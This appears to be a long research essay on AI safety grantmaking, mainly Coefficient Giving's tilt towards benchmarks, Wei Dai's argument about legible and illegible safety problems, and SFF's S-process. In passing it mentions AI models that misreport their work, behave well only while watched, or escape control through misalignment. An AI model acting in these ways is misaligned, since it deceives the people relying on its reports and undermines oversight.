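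The list was also out of date. A grantmaker at the funder replied that some approved grants had yet to appear on it, and called $28 million a modest underestimate. But *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put the year's spending on technical safety research at roughly $50 million, and on benchmarks at roughly $25 million. Coefficient Giving later gave the technical total as $46 million. Its $168 million figure for 2024 also covers security (such as protecting models from theft) and fieldbuilding (such as training programmes).

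| What the total covers | Evaluations and benchmarks | Total for 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants on the public list by October | $19 million | $28 million | 68% |
| Technical safety, Berger's 2025 review | $25 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Technical safety, 2026 letter | $25 million | $46 million | 54% |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $25 million | $168 million | 15% |

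The best estimate for technical safety's share is probably about half, which is still a lot. The 15% figure for evaluations is too low, because some of the fieldbuilding money also paid for them. Berger mentions a task force of software engineers who were writing evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the $25 million may also belong to 2023, since most of it came from a call for proposals that opened that November.

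The analyst also reported that grants for work other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. This figure is much less reliable than the 68%. In Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra, who then ran the technical safety grants, estimated that they had totalled only about $25 million in 2022, so the analyst must have defined the category differently. On the funder's own figures, technical safety grants outside the benchmarks came to between $21 million and $25 million in 2024, which looks flat compared with Cotra's estimate. Cotra and Berger may not have used the same definition either, so it would be unwise to rely much on any trend before 2024.

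The $25 million paid for legible outputs, but few of them were alignment research. Coefficient Giving had asked for benchmarks that test how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, could do consequential work in the real world. Proposals to measure a model's alignment or values were ineligible. The invented team with its 500 office tasks would probably not have been funded, because its tasks measure whether a model misreports its work, while the funder wanted to know how much work a model could do.

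### Six explanations for one number

A preference for visible results is one of at least six possible reasons for the tilt. We would expect different things to have happened next depending on which reasons are correct.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A one-off call for benchmarks | The share falls once the call's money runs out |
| Too few staff | Work that takes long to judge gains ground as the team grows |
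| Demand from policymakers | The money goes to tests that governments use |
| Few good proposals on other topics | Other work grows when good applicants turn up |
| One grantmaker's interests | The mix changes when that person moves on |
| A preference for visible results | The tilt survives new staff and new calls, and theory still struggles |

The call for benchmarks accounts for most of the 68%. It closed in July 2024 after giving out its $25 million, and the grantmaker who answered the analyst said that much of the past year's technical funding had come through it. But the funder had chosen to request benchmarks rather than theorems. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) explained that some experts expected AI systems to outperform professionals at virtually everything within decades, while others thought people had overstated what the systems could do. Existing tests couldn't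 settle the disagreement. The funder hoped that harder tests would persuade sceptics if AI systems scored high and reassure the worried if they scored low, giving policymakers a consensus to work from.

Cotra wanted benchmarks to help other people judge what AI models could do, because researchers and politicians were drawing opposite conclusions from the same models. A funder who only wanted something tangible to show would also fund benchmarks, but should be willing to accept easy ones. The call was for suites whose hardest tasks would take a human expert a few hours or more, with a higher standard for tests based on games, because skill at chess reveals little about skill at a job. These requirements make a project slower and more likely to fail, so they are moderate evidence that Cotra's stated reason was the real one.

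On the same day, the funder opened a second call for other research on the real-world effects of language models, such as randomised trials of productivity, opinion polls and expert forecasts, all of which produce visible results. According to Coefficient Giving, the call closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants. A general preference for visible results doesn't explain such a gap between the two calls, although a shortage of good applicants might.

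Governments wanted the benchmarks. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy could cite British and American government testers who had used some of them, including a set of cybersecurity challenges called Cybench, on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Sixteen AI companies had also signed safety commitments in 2024. Such commitments often take effect only when a model passes some threshold of ability, so companies need tests that can detect when that happens. Berger noted that politicians became less interested in AI safety during 2024, but the call was already open by then.

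People who did the work support the staffing explanation. All three members of an earlier technical team left in 2021. Cotra began making grants in late 2022 and spent the first months rescuing projects that lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A single call with common criteria lets one person compare many proposals efficiently, which may have been part of its appeal.

Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, agreed that limited capacity had held the team back, but said that when they looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few "excellent, shovel-ready" projects. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* likewise attributes most gaps in the field to a lack of promising applications. A funder has an obvious interest in this explanation, and its calls for proposals affect which applications it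 receives. The "shovel-ready" standard also suits teams building benchmarks better than it suits theorists.

Cotra led the benchmark call and in 2024 moved to tracking AI capabilities, which the benchmarks measure. When a team has one senior grantmaker, an apparent institutional preference may just reflect that person's research interests.

Knowing why applications were rejected would help separate these explanations, but outsiders rarely know the reasons. Open Philanthropy has warned applicants that they can't infer the reason from the rejection alone. The funder's later choices are therefore the better test.

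### The 2025 call for proposals

The next big call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with stars for the staff's favourites and daggers for topics that faced a high bar.

| Group of topics | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
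| Understanding models' internals | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** |

Of the 21 areas, only the two under "trust from first principles" are mainly theoretical. One is estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing, and the other is explaining why training produces the kinds of networks it does. A broader definition would bring the total to at most four by adding the two "other approaches", which are conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence.

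Experimental topics received seven of the eight stars (88%), but they also made up 81% of the areas on the list, so the stars show little bias toward them. The one area devoted to benchmarks, for methods of studying networks' internals, received no star. This is some evidence against a simple preference for countable results, though the funder was running a separate call for evaluations at the same time, which weakens it.

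Two of the three daggers marked conceptual work and new plans for superintelligence. In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy said that these topics had a poor record of progress and that its staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals" from misdirected ones. This is the closest thing in the funder's own record to the mechanism the hypothesis needs, since it amounts to admitting that a topic can face a higher bar partly because the funder's staff can't judge it.

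However, the same warning appears under the third dagger, which marks an engineering topic, building language models that are easier to understand. Staff expertise seems to have mattered more than whether the work was theoretical. The funder also conceded that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. A team with different training might have put the daggers elsewhere, which would weaken any explanation based on donors' general preference for concrete work.

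For theory, the guide recommended experiments wherever they could answer the question, with an exception for questions that experiments cannot settle alone, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave. Applicants had to check that their assumptions held in real networks, and the funder preferred them to test their results regularly, first on toy models and then on real ones. This might help our theorist, who by the second year could show the funder a network that adds two-digit numbers, but it would shut out a theorist whose ideas could not be tested until the fourth year.

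People with new plans for superintelligence could apply for three to six months of funding to write a fuller proposal. This seems sensible for ideas that nobody can judge yet, because it costs little to clarify an idea before deciding whether to fund the research. The offer also suggests that Coefficient Giving does not simply dislike work that is hard to judge.

All of this concerns the staff, but the first claim in the chain is about donors. The main donor, Good Ventures, has limited the agenda at least once. Open Philanthropy reported that its staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. This is good evidence that a donor's preferences can affect what a professional grantmaker funds, but poor evidence about the role of legibility, because Good Ventures had decided that by default it would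 not expand into new causes and might also have declined a very legible one.

### From $46 million to over $1 billion

By March 2025, Berger regretted how slowly the funder had expanded its technical grants. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior people and disappointment with what earlier grants had achieved, though he doesn't say which grants. Such disappointment can mislead a funder when research is as slow as the theorist's. Berger also came to think the funder had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical work more productive.

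According to the review, grantmakers also practise predicting the main outcomes of the grants they approve, then track whether they were right. This counts against warm glow, which predicts that funders will avoid finding out what their money did. The practice could still lead grantmakers to favour legible work, though this is a guess. "The team will test a dozen models by December" is easy to score. A prediction about the theorist would be more like "there is a 15% chance of a useful theorem within five years", and a grantmaker would need to make many such grants and wait years to learn whether 15% was right.

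Technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total covered more than 200 grants, averaging under $800,000 each. Berger's letter about 2025 doesn't break down the total by topic. Benchmarks would have needed about $79 million to keep a half share, roughly three times the amount awarded in the first benchmark call. That is possible, given the second call for evaluations, but the letter contains no evidence of it.

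In its March letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By September, it expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, compared with $351 million in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August alone. The head of its AI work gave two main reasons for the increase: transformative AI looked likely to arrive sooner, and organisations needed time to grow before a possible wave of new donations.

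To spend at this rate, the funder shortened its investigations and removed layers of approval. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This could help or hurt the theorist. An odd proposal has a better chance when it must convince two people instead of a committee, but those two people have less time to understand it and may rely on whatever they can check quickly, such as the applicant's reputation.

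New donors could add to the pressure. In his letter, Berger wrote that he expected growth and more donors to create a "somewhat appropriate" temptation towards caution, and that he wanted to keep making bets that seem weird. This is only a statement of intent, but it shows that the chief executive sees the danger.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on both alignment theory and experiments, and hopes to find methods that justify more confidence in AI systems, or else to discover the obstacles that make alignment hard. The grant is evidence that the funder does not consistently choose whatever is easiest to judge.

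The sum is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Even the guaranteed part is more than twice what the funder spent on all technical safety research in 2024. Resolution hasn't said how it will divide the money between theory and experiments. If only a quarter of the guaranteed part goes to theory, theory would get $27 million, slightly more than the whole benchmark call.

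The conditions on the other $52 million do look legible, because anyone can count new employees or read an invoice for computing time without knowing any mathematics. But they measure the inputs to the research, and Resolution could hire everyone it wants and use all its computers without proving anything worth knowing. The funder can probably use the conditions to judge whether the organisation can absorb more money, which is reasonable to ask of a new group.

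The conditions on the $52 million could still influence the research. They give Resolution a reason to hire quickly, perhaps more quickly than it can find good people, and to favour projects that use a lot of computing power over theoretical work. The incentive to use more computing power should be fairly weak, because the money depends on need as well as growth, and Resolution intended to use AI models heavily anyway. Making the $52 million depend on proving a theorem in the second year would have been worse, because it would have encouraged the team to pick an easy one.

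A defender of the hypothesis could better reply that the funder may have warmed to theory because it is now faster to do and easier to verify. Resolution argues that AI models can now make real progress in theory, and that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments that merely try to improve a score. If that is right, the timing fits. But a proof that software has checked still isn't a legible output if the funder can't judge its importance. The hypothesis also becomes impossible to disprove if theory counts as legible only when the funder pays for it.

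The grant may also get around the problem shown by the daggers. Staff who can't tell a good theoretical proposal from a bad one can fund people who can. They made one decision about a team, which took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Resolution will make the dozens of later decisions about which mathematics to pursue. The grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to support research elsewhere. This is good for theory as a whole, but less obviously good for a theorist whose ideas Irving's team finds unpromising, because the largest funder still hasn't learned to judge those ideas itself.

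Coefficient Giving moved even faster for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. There was no research to assess yet, so the decision must have rested largely on the idea and on Tsimerman, whose medal is among the easiest qualifications for a funder to recognise.

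The two grants make a settled dislike of theory very unlikely. They are still consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which funders will pay for work they can't evaluate if they easily recognise the people doing it. Under that version, our theorist, who has no medal and no famous colleagues, would be in much the same position as before.

### The grants with names

The funder's grants database is too incomplete to repeat the 2024 count for later years. Manifund reports that the main AI list showed 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million for 2026 by the start of November. Including an AI-related fund that Manifund also tracks, the 2026 total is $286.9 million, less than the funder says it committed in August. The database is missing the grants to Resolution and Tsimerman and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. The funder's largest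 grant is among those missing. Berger had warned in 2025 that the database was becoming less accurate, partly because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

The funder has named four large AI grants from 2026, which can at least be sorted by hand.

| Recipient | Amount | Kind of work | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment theory and experiments | 52% |
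| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Technical safety research | 23% |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Benchmarks, data and economics | 22% |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Bringing in mathematicians | 3% |

Evaluations therefore account for at most 22% of this money, since Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, also does work other than evaluations. Redwood's $36 million in 2025 and BlueDot's $25.6 million of general support that year were not mainly for benchmarks.

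The 22% is not comparable with the 68% because it covers only grants that Coefficient chose to publicise, and Coefficient may prefer to announce surprising ones. The four grants also total only $308 million. If they all count towards an expected total of $1 billion, the share for evaluations could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the remaining $692 million pays for evaluations, to 76%, if all of it does. Neither extreme is plausible, but only a breakdown from Coefficient could narrow the range much.

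## The dispute over working on legible problems

Benchmarks and other evaluations received about half of Coefficient Giving's technical safety money in 2024. Even if a preference for visible results caused this, the preference would be a fault only if it did harm. A funder could fairly argue that people at least learn something about today's models from a benchmark, while they may learn nothing from a failed theory.

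Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, thinks the cost could be severe. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving the safety problems everyone can see may leave the world in more danger. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
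2. There is a high risk that they will deploy it while problems they don't understand remain unsolved.
3. Solving a problem they understand therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the others.
4. Some of the others threaten human survival.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for anyone mainly concerned with survival, much like work that makes AI more capable. He argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then have a reason to wait. He adds that funders probably overlook the same problems as leaders do, so those problems get little money.

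### Dai's examples

The original post gave no examples of illegible problems. Dai explained that most readers would not understand an example or would dismiss it as unreal, which would distract them from the general point. So many people asked for examples anyway that he wrote *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which has 25 main entries in four groups.

| Group | Entries | An example, in plain words |
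|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 6 | What would make a moral claim true, if anything |
| Flaws in particular theories and plans | 8 | Problems with building AI that lets people correct it |
| Human nature and AI | 4 | AI gives some people great power, which corrupts them |
| Strategy | 7 | A short pause in AI development may achieve far less than a long one |

*Wei Dai's Shortform* also mentions the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness. This topic is close to the research on digital minds that Good Ventures declined to fund.

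Much of the list falls outside alignment research. For example, a model could do exactly what its users intend and still give them power that corrupts them. An alignment funder that ignores this problem may simply be staying within its remit.

Someone who accepts that these problems are real might still put them off. One commenter suggested building AI that accepts correction first and dealing with most of the philosophy afterwards. Dai considers this enormously risky. AI systems could extend philosophical arguments further than anyone has time to read, and many people would be tempted to let the systems draw the conclusions too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in an interview summarised in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He expected people to foresee problems and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI.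 People may do so for a model that deceives its users, but it is harder to believe they would for a question that philosophers have debated for centuries.

### Whether leaders would wait

The replies to Dai mostly dispute the claim that leaders hold back when they can see a problem. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third noted that software companies have rushed releases ever since they became able to fix faults later with an update.

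The 20% case is only a prediction, and the Grok case is weak evidence about dangerous systems. An offensive chatbot is embarrassing, but leaders might be more careful with a system that could kill everyone.

Dai answered that one could replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". With that change the argument holds, but it covers fewer problems. His examples are left-wing bias for xAI and, for most companies, models that help terrorists build bioweapons or say they want humanity to die out. Misreporting work, the subject of the benchmark team's 500 office tasks, evidently doesn't hold up deployment on its own, since companies already sell models that sometimes do it.

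A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the chance that leaders would hold back a system because of some legible problem. If they would deploy it regardless, solving the problem lowers the risk of catastrophe by a. If they would have waited, solving it ends the wait early and raises the risk by b, because there is less time for everything else. The expected change in risk is:

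q × b − (1 − q) × a

The work does harm only if q is greater than a / (a + b). If a is two percentage points and b is one, solving the problem does harm only if leaders are more than two-thirds likely to wait. Nobody knows the real values, but someone who thinks leaders rarely wait has little reason to share Dai's worry.

That person should also expect less from Dai's remedy. Making an illegible problem legible delays deployment only if leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. If they don't, the main benefit is that more researchers may try to solve the problem, which is useful but far from "almost as good as solving it".

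One commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* had lost faith in persuading decision-makers of anything that isn't profitable for them to understand. The commenter argued that a chief executive who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors, and might lose the job or fall behind competitors. Another commenter replied that the heads of the main AI companies would gladly accept a solution to the problem of losing control of AI, because they would be victims too. Dai thinks governments will have to override the market through regulation or international agreements. If he is right, problems need to be legible to governments, which may wait even if companies would not.

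### What solving a legible problem does to the others

Dai traced the idea to his unease on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. A commenter used the same case to argue against Dai. Carlsmith would be working on the model spec, which describes how a company's models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec.

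Legible work can also prepare researchers for illegible work. In a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the argument that we may need to learn from aligning current systems before we can align systems more capable than ourselves. Dai doubts some of the details and would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. But he gives no general reason to think that illegible problems don't require such preparation.

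John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a conclusion close to Dai's for a different reason. He is less worried that progress on legible problems will make people overconfident and more worried that it often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People can only mark down the faults they notice, so the training may remove the obvious faults and leave the rest. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024) likewise criticizes the method for covering up misalignment while advancing AI.

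Wentworth distrusted Dai's reasoning because it opposes a good change on the grounds that other people will react badly. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reply is fair, but Wentworth's version is easier to test because it concerns what a method does to a model rather than how executives will respond.

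Neither version gives much reason to oppose benchmarks. Dai opposes solving legible problems while illegible ones remain, and a benchmark doesn't solve a problem. One commenter cited research on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If attacks keep beating defences, the results could support more cautious policy. By Dai's standards, tests that reveal unexpected dangers are among the best work a funder can support.

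People may treat a good score as permission to deploy. A company that passes every test on a regulator's list may feel safe, even if nobody has thought of a test for the worst problem. As a remedy, Dai and a commenter called WillPetillo discussed convincing leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. That seems worth trying, but a leader who accepts it has no obvious way of knowing when it is safe to deploy.

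Dai goes further, arguing that once an illegible problem has been made legible, trying to solve it can become harmful if other illegible problems remain, so organisations should be ready to change direction. One commenter objected that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to clarify it. The objection is persuasive, since researchers often find out what a problem is by failing to solve it. Funders would also find it hard to change direction as Dai suggests, because a five-year grant might turn from useful to harmful in its third year.

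### Where the line falls

Dai admits that legibility is a spectrum, which he treats as two categories for simplicity. A harder problem is that legibility depends on the reader. A commenter called interstice said that the case for stopping AI development is already legible enough to people who worry about extinction, so the bottleneck is convincing everyone else. Dai replied that this approach relies too heavily on the problem of a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody solved that problem, he argued, the public would see no remaining reason to wait.

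Specialists also disagree. One commenter noted that the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, seems obvious to some AI safety writers, while others think it isn't an issue once alignment is solved.

Another commenter distinguished four reasons why a problem might be illegible. It may affect only future systems, it may take a long argument to explain, people may misunderstand existing systems, or the problem may be politically or emotionally inconvenient. A funder would need to respond differently to each. A clearer paper might help when the argument is long, but it would do little to persuade a politician who understands the problem and would rather not discuss it.

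Defining illegible problems as important can also assume the conclusion that they deserve more money. The description of Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, calls illegible problems "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar". But a funder reading many obscure proposals doesn't know which of them concern anything important. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason".

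### Why a funder might insist on legible work

Dai compares legible and illegible problems that are equally tractable, but the commenter who defended Carlsmith's move pointed out that they usually aren't. Researchers make faster progress when they can demonstrate a problem in a real model, try a fix and see whether it worked. The commenter thinks the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, when the problems will probably be easiest to demonstrate. A funder who waits for problems to become legible may therefore get more progress per dollar, if enough time is left.

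Quick feedback also protects researchers from fooling themselves. *Eli's shortform feed*, a discussion thread, includes the suggestion that some very bright people are 100 or 1,000 times better than others at avoiding confirmation bias, and that the lack of feedback matters most to those who are bad at it. The figures are guesses, but even if they are roughly right, a funder can't identify the careful researchers by asking them, since those who are fooling themselves will also say that the work is going well. So experiments that could have failed are useful even to a funder who believes that the best theorists don't need them.

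A commenter on Dai's post who had given up a lot of income to work on neglected problems raised the same difficulty, asking how anyone could tell who was doing worthwhile work and who was "just wasting time". Dai has a related worry about AI systems that give philosophical advice: he thinks it is much easier to make a system appear competent at philosophy than to make it competent, which could give people a false sense of security. A funder reading philosophical research could easily be misled in the same way.

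Legible results also make it harder for grantmakers to favour friends. A grantmaker who can't judge the work will probably fall back on reputation, and a good result that a stranger can check is one of the few things an applicant without connections can offer. Such a result also gives the grantmaker something to show the donor, who can't distinguish an honest "I trusted this person" from favouritism.

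Regulators need legible results even more than funders do. A government can require a company to run a test before release, but it can't enforce a half-finished definition of trustworthiness. If Dai is right that regulation will have to override the market, somebody must define the dangers in terms a regulator can check.

These are strong reasons to want work that someone can check. They are much weaker reasons to choose only problems that leaders already understand.

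### An illegible problem with a legible result

The dispute is confusing partly because people use "legible" for both the problem and the research result. Either can be legible without the other, as these four invented projects show.

| | Output is legible | Output is illegible |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem is legible** | A benchmark of models that misreport their work | A theorem about when inspecting a network can guarantee its behaviour |
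| **Problem is illegible** | An experiment on whether AI advice makes bad philosophy more convincing | A long essay on what would make moral claims true |

Although the theorist's output is illegible, any executive can understand the problem it addresses, which is that a model might behave well only while somebody is watching. Dai's argument therefore supports the theorist less than one might expect. If the theorem eventually reassured leaders, it could bring deployment closer, whereas the benchmark team's results might give them a reason to wait.

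Dai's worry about AI advice is an example of an illegible problem. A philosopher might ask for $150,000 to study whether people can rely on AI systems for moral questions that nobody knows how to settle. A funder who likes benchmarks might ask for a 500-question philosophy exam and a ranking of models. The exam would need agreed answers, so it would leave out the unsettled questions the philosopher wants to study. A more patient funder might ask only for progress on the problem, but in the second year would not be able to tell whether there had been any.

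The funder could instead ask for an experiment within six months. Philosophers write 200 short arguments and plant a logical gap in half of them. An older and a newer model each write a commentary on every argument, and readers use one of the commentaries to decide whether to accept the argument. The results might look like this:

| Commentary from | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Difference |
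|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Newer model | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

In this invented result, the newer model makes readers more willing to accept arguments but worse at telling good ones from bad. An official with no philosophical training could understand that within a minute, and a second team could repeat the experiment. But the problem would still be unsolved. The experimenters know where they planted the gaps in the arguments, while in a real moral dispute nobody has a set of known correct answers to check against, and a model could do well on the planted gaps yet give terrible advice. The funder should therefore ask the philosopher to state in advance which part of the problem the experiment leaves out.

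The funder could also ask whether the work has made the problem more legible. Dai would measure his success by how far understanding has spread among company leaders, officials and voters, and he concedes that his reach beyond the LessWrong forum has been limited. The philosopher could test this by asking 30 officials to explain the problem in their own words before and after reading about the experiment. The test would cost little, and its results would be hard to fake if someone else marked the answers.

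For problems that don't yet allow an experiment, a commenter on Dai's list proposed asking for a "catastrophe story", a plausible account of how leaving the problem unsolved would go badly wrong even if the AI were aligned and accepted correction. Researchers would record the hours they spent looking for one. The longer they searched without finding a story, the less likely the problem would be to matter.

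How much a failed search for a clear story should lower a funder's confidence that a problem is real depends on how easy such stories are to find. Suppose a funder starts 50% confident that a problem is real, and that 100 hours of work on a real problem has a 30% chance of producing a clear story. After 300 hours without one, the funder's confidence should fall to about 26%. If the chance is only 5% per 100 hours, it should fall only to about 46%. Both figures optimistically assume that nobody ever writes a convincing story about an unreal problem. The log is still worth having, because it takes almost no effort to keep and the funder can see what the researcher tried.

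The funder could make a similar request of the theorist, who expects most of the first year's definitions to fail, by asking for the counterexample that ruled out each failed definition. A hired mathematician could probably check five of these counterexamples in an afternoon, though five failed definitions would be weak evidence about the sixth.

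## Regranting and the S-process

A funder who can't tell a good theory from a bad one can leave the choice to somebody who can. Coefficient Giving did this once, on a very large scale, with Resolution. Regranting and the S-process are ways to do it routinely. In regranting, chosen individuals each get a budget and make grants on their own judgement. In the S-process, software combines the judgements of several evaluators. In both, the donor doesn't pick the projects, so a donor's taste for visible results should matter less, unless the people who pick them share it.

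### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run S-process rounds since 2019. The "S" stands for simulation. The steps below come from SFF's description of its 2025 round and an account by someone who evaluated grants in the second round of 2021, so some details may have changed.

1. The donor chooses the evaluators. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, looked for a variety of views and a mix of old and new faces, then left part of the selection to chance.
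2. The evaluators read the applications and declare conflicts of interest. In 2021 an evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but not fund it.
3. For each applicant, every evaluator draws a curve of how much good another dollar would do. The 2021 software had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. Evaluators also drew a curve for "hold", which meant keeping the money for a later round.
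4. The evaluators meet, argue and revise their curves. The software points out where they disagree most.
5. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, stating how useful it would be to let each one direct another dollar.
6. The software simulates the spending. In 2021 the evaluators took automated turns, each putting $1,000 into whichever applicant they valued most at that point.
7. The donor makes any final adjustments and pays.

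The S-process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody can accept. Nobody votes on the grants, and an applicant doesn't need a majority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes this as deliberate.

### Three evaluators and two projects

Suppose a donor has $300,000 to divide between the benchmark team and the theorist. The theorist needs $100,000 for the year and couldn't use more. The benchmark team could spend all $300,000, since it can always write more tasks. Three evaluators rate the value of another dollar from 0 to 10.

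| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, first dollar | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Benchmark, last of 300,000 dollars | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Theory, each dollar up to $100,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |

A committee that averages the scores gives the theorist nothing, because even the last dollar given to the benchmark scores higher than the first dollar given to the theorist. If each evaluator directs a third of the money instead, A spends $100,000 on the theorist, while B and C together spend $200,000 on the benchmark. The theorist's funding for the year then depends on how much the donor trusts A.

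| How the donor divides the money | Benchmark | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| By average score | $300,000 | $0 |
| Equal shares for A, B and C | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A gets half as much as B or C | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| A gets nothing | $300,000 | $0 |

Averaging works against the theorist partly because A can't give a score above 10. If A honestly thought the theory was worth 50 and could enter that score, the average would be 18 and the theorist would come first. The 2021 evaluator thought honest estimates should have differed between applicants by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered scores that far apart. Without the limit, though, A could take over the whole budget by exaggerating. The S-process avoids this because it compares each evaluator's scores only with that evaluator's other scores.

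It also gives almost no weight to strong objections. Suppose B and C think the theory would do serious harm and want to score it at −5. Under equal shares, A's $100,000 still goes to the theorist. The 2021 evaluator considered this a real weakness and suggested letting people enter negative numbers that everyone could see. At the start of that round, any evaluator could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the grant itself. The evaluators unanimously gave up this right because otherwise anyone who stayed silent would seem to endorse every grant.

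The default curve in 2021 would also have hurt applicants with small budgets, such as a theorist who honestly asks for one salary. It fell in a straight line to zero at the last useful dollar. If two applicants start at 10, and one can use $100,000 while the other can use $1 million, then after $50,000 each the first has dropped to 5 and the second only to 9.5. The software would therefore stop funding the small project long before it had enough, unless the evaluators adjusted the curve by hand. The evaluator advised applicants to ask for a lot of money. The organisers were planning to allow other curves, which would fix this.

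### The 2025 round

In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. Tallinn funded all of them as general support, which recipients may spend as they see fit. Six of the twelve evaluators worked in the main track, three in a track concerned with freedom, and three in a track concerned with fairness. Someone who sorted the recipients by cause, mostly from their websites, estimated that 86% of the money went to AI.

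| Cause | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million to $30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million to $2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophes | $0.2 million | $0.0 million to $0.3 million |
| Everything else, including longevity and forecasting | $2.1 million | $1.3 million to $2.9 million |

"AI" here includes journalism, lobbying and policy research, so we can learn little about alignment from the table and nothing about legibility. SFF's own list of grants is more useful because it shows how much each recipient got from each track and from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth evaluator that uses the average of everybody's curves. These amounts allow a rough test of the toy example with real grants.

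Thirty of the 88 recipients got money from only one track and none from the simulated average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that warns of extinction from AI, got $1.56 million from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the average. FAR AI, a research non-profit, got $243,000 from the three tracks together and another $676,000 from the average. One would expect this if MIRI had a few strong supporters and FAR AI had many mild ones, but MIRI's zero from the average could also mean that other evaluators had already given it enough.

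Theorists don't fit the pattern, however, because averaging apparently did them no harm, contrary to expectation. By a rough count, seven of the recommendations, worth $1.67 million, went to people or groups who mainly do theory, such as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. These recipients got almost 10% of the money allocated by averaging, but only about 4% of the money that the evaluators allocated themselves. A broader definition of theory narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

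The most likely explanation is that enough of the twelve evaluators thought well of these theorists' work that it didn't need a lone champion. If so, the choice of evaluators helped theory more than the S-process's arithmetic did. Twelve software engineers using the same software might have funded no theory. However, the sums are small enough that one large grant accounts for much of the difference.

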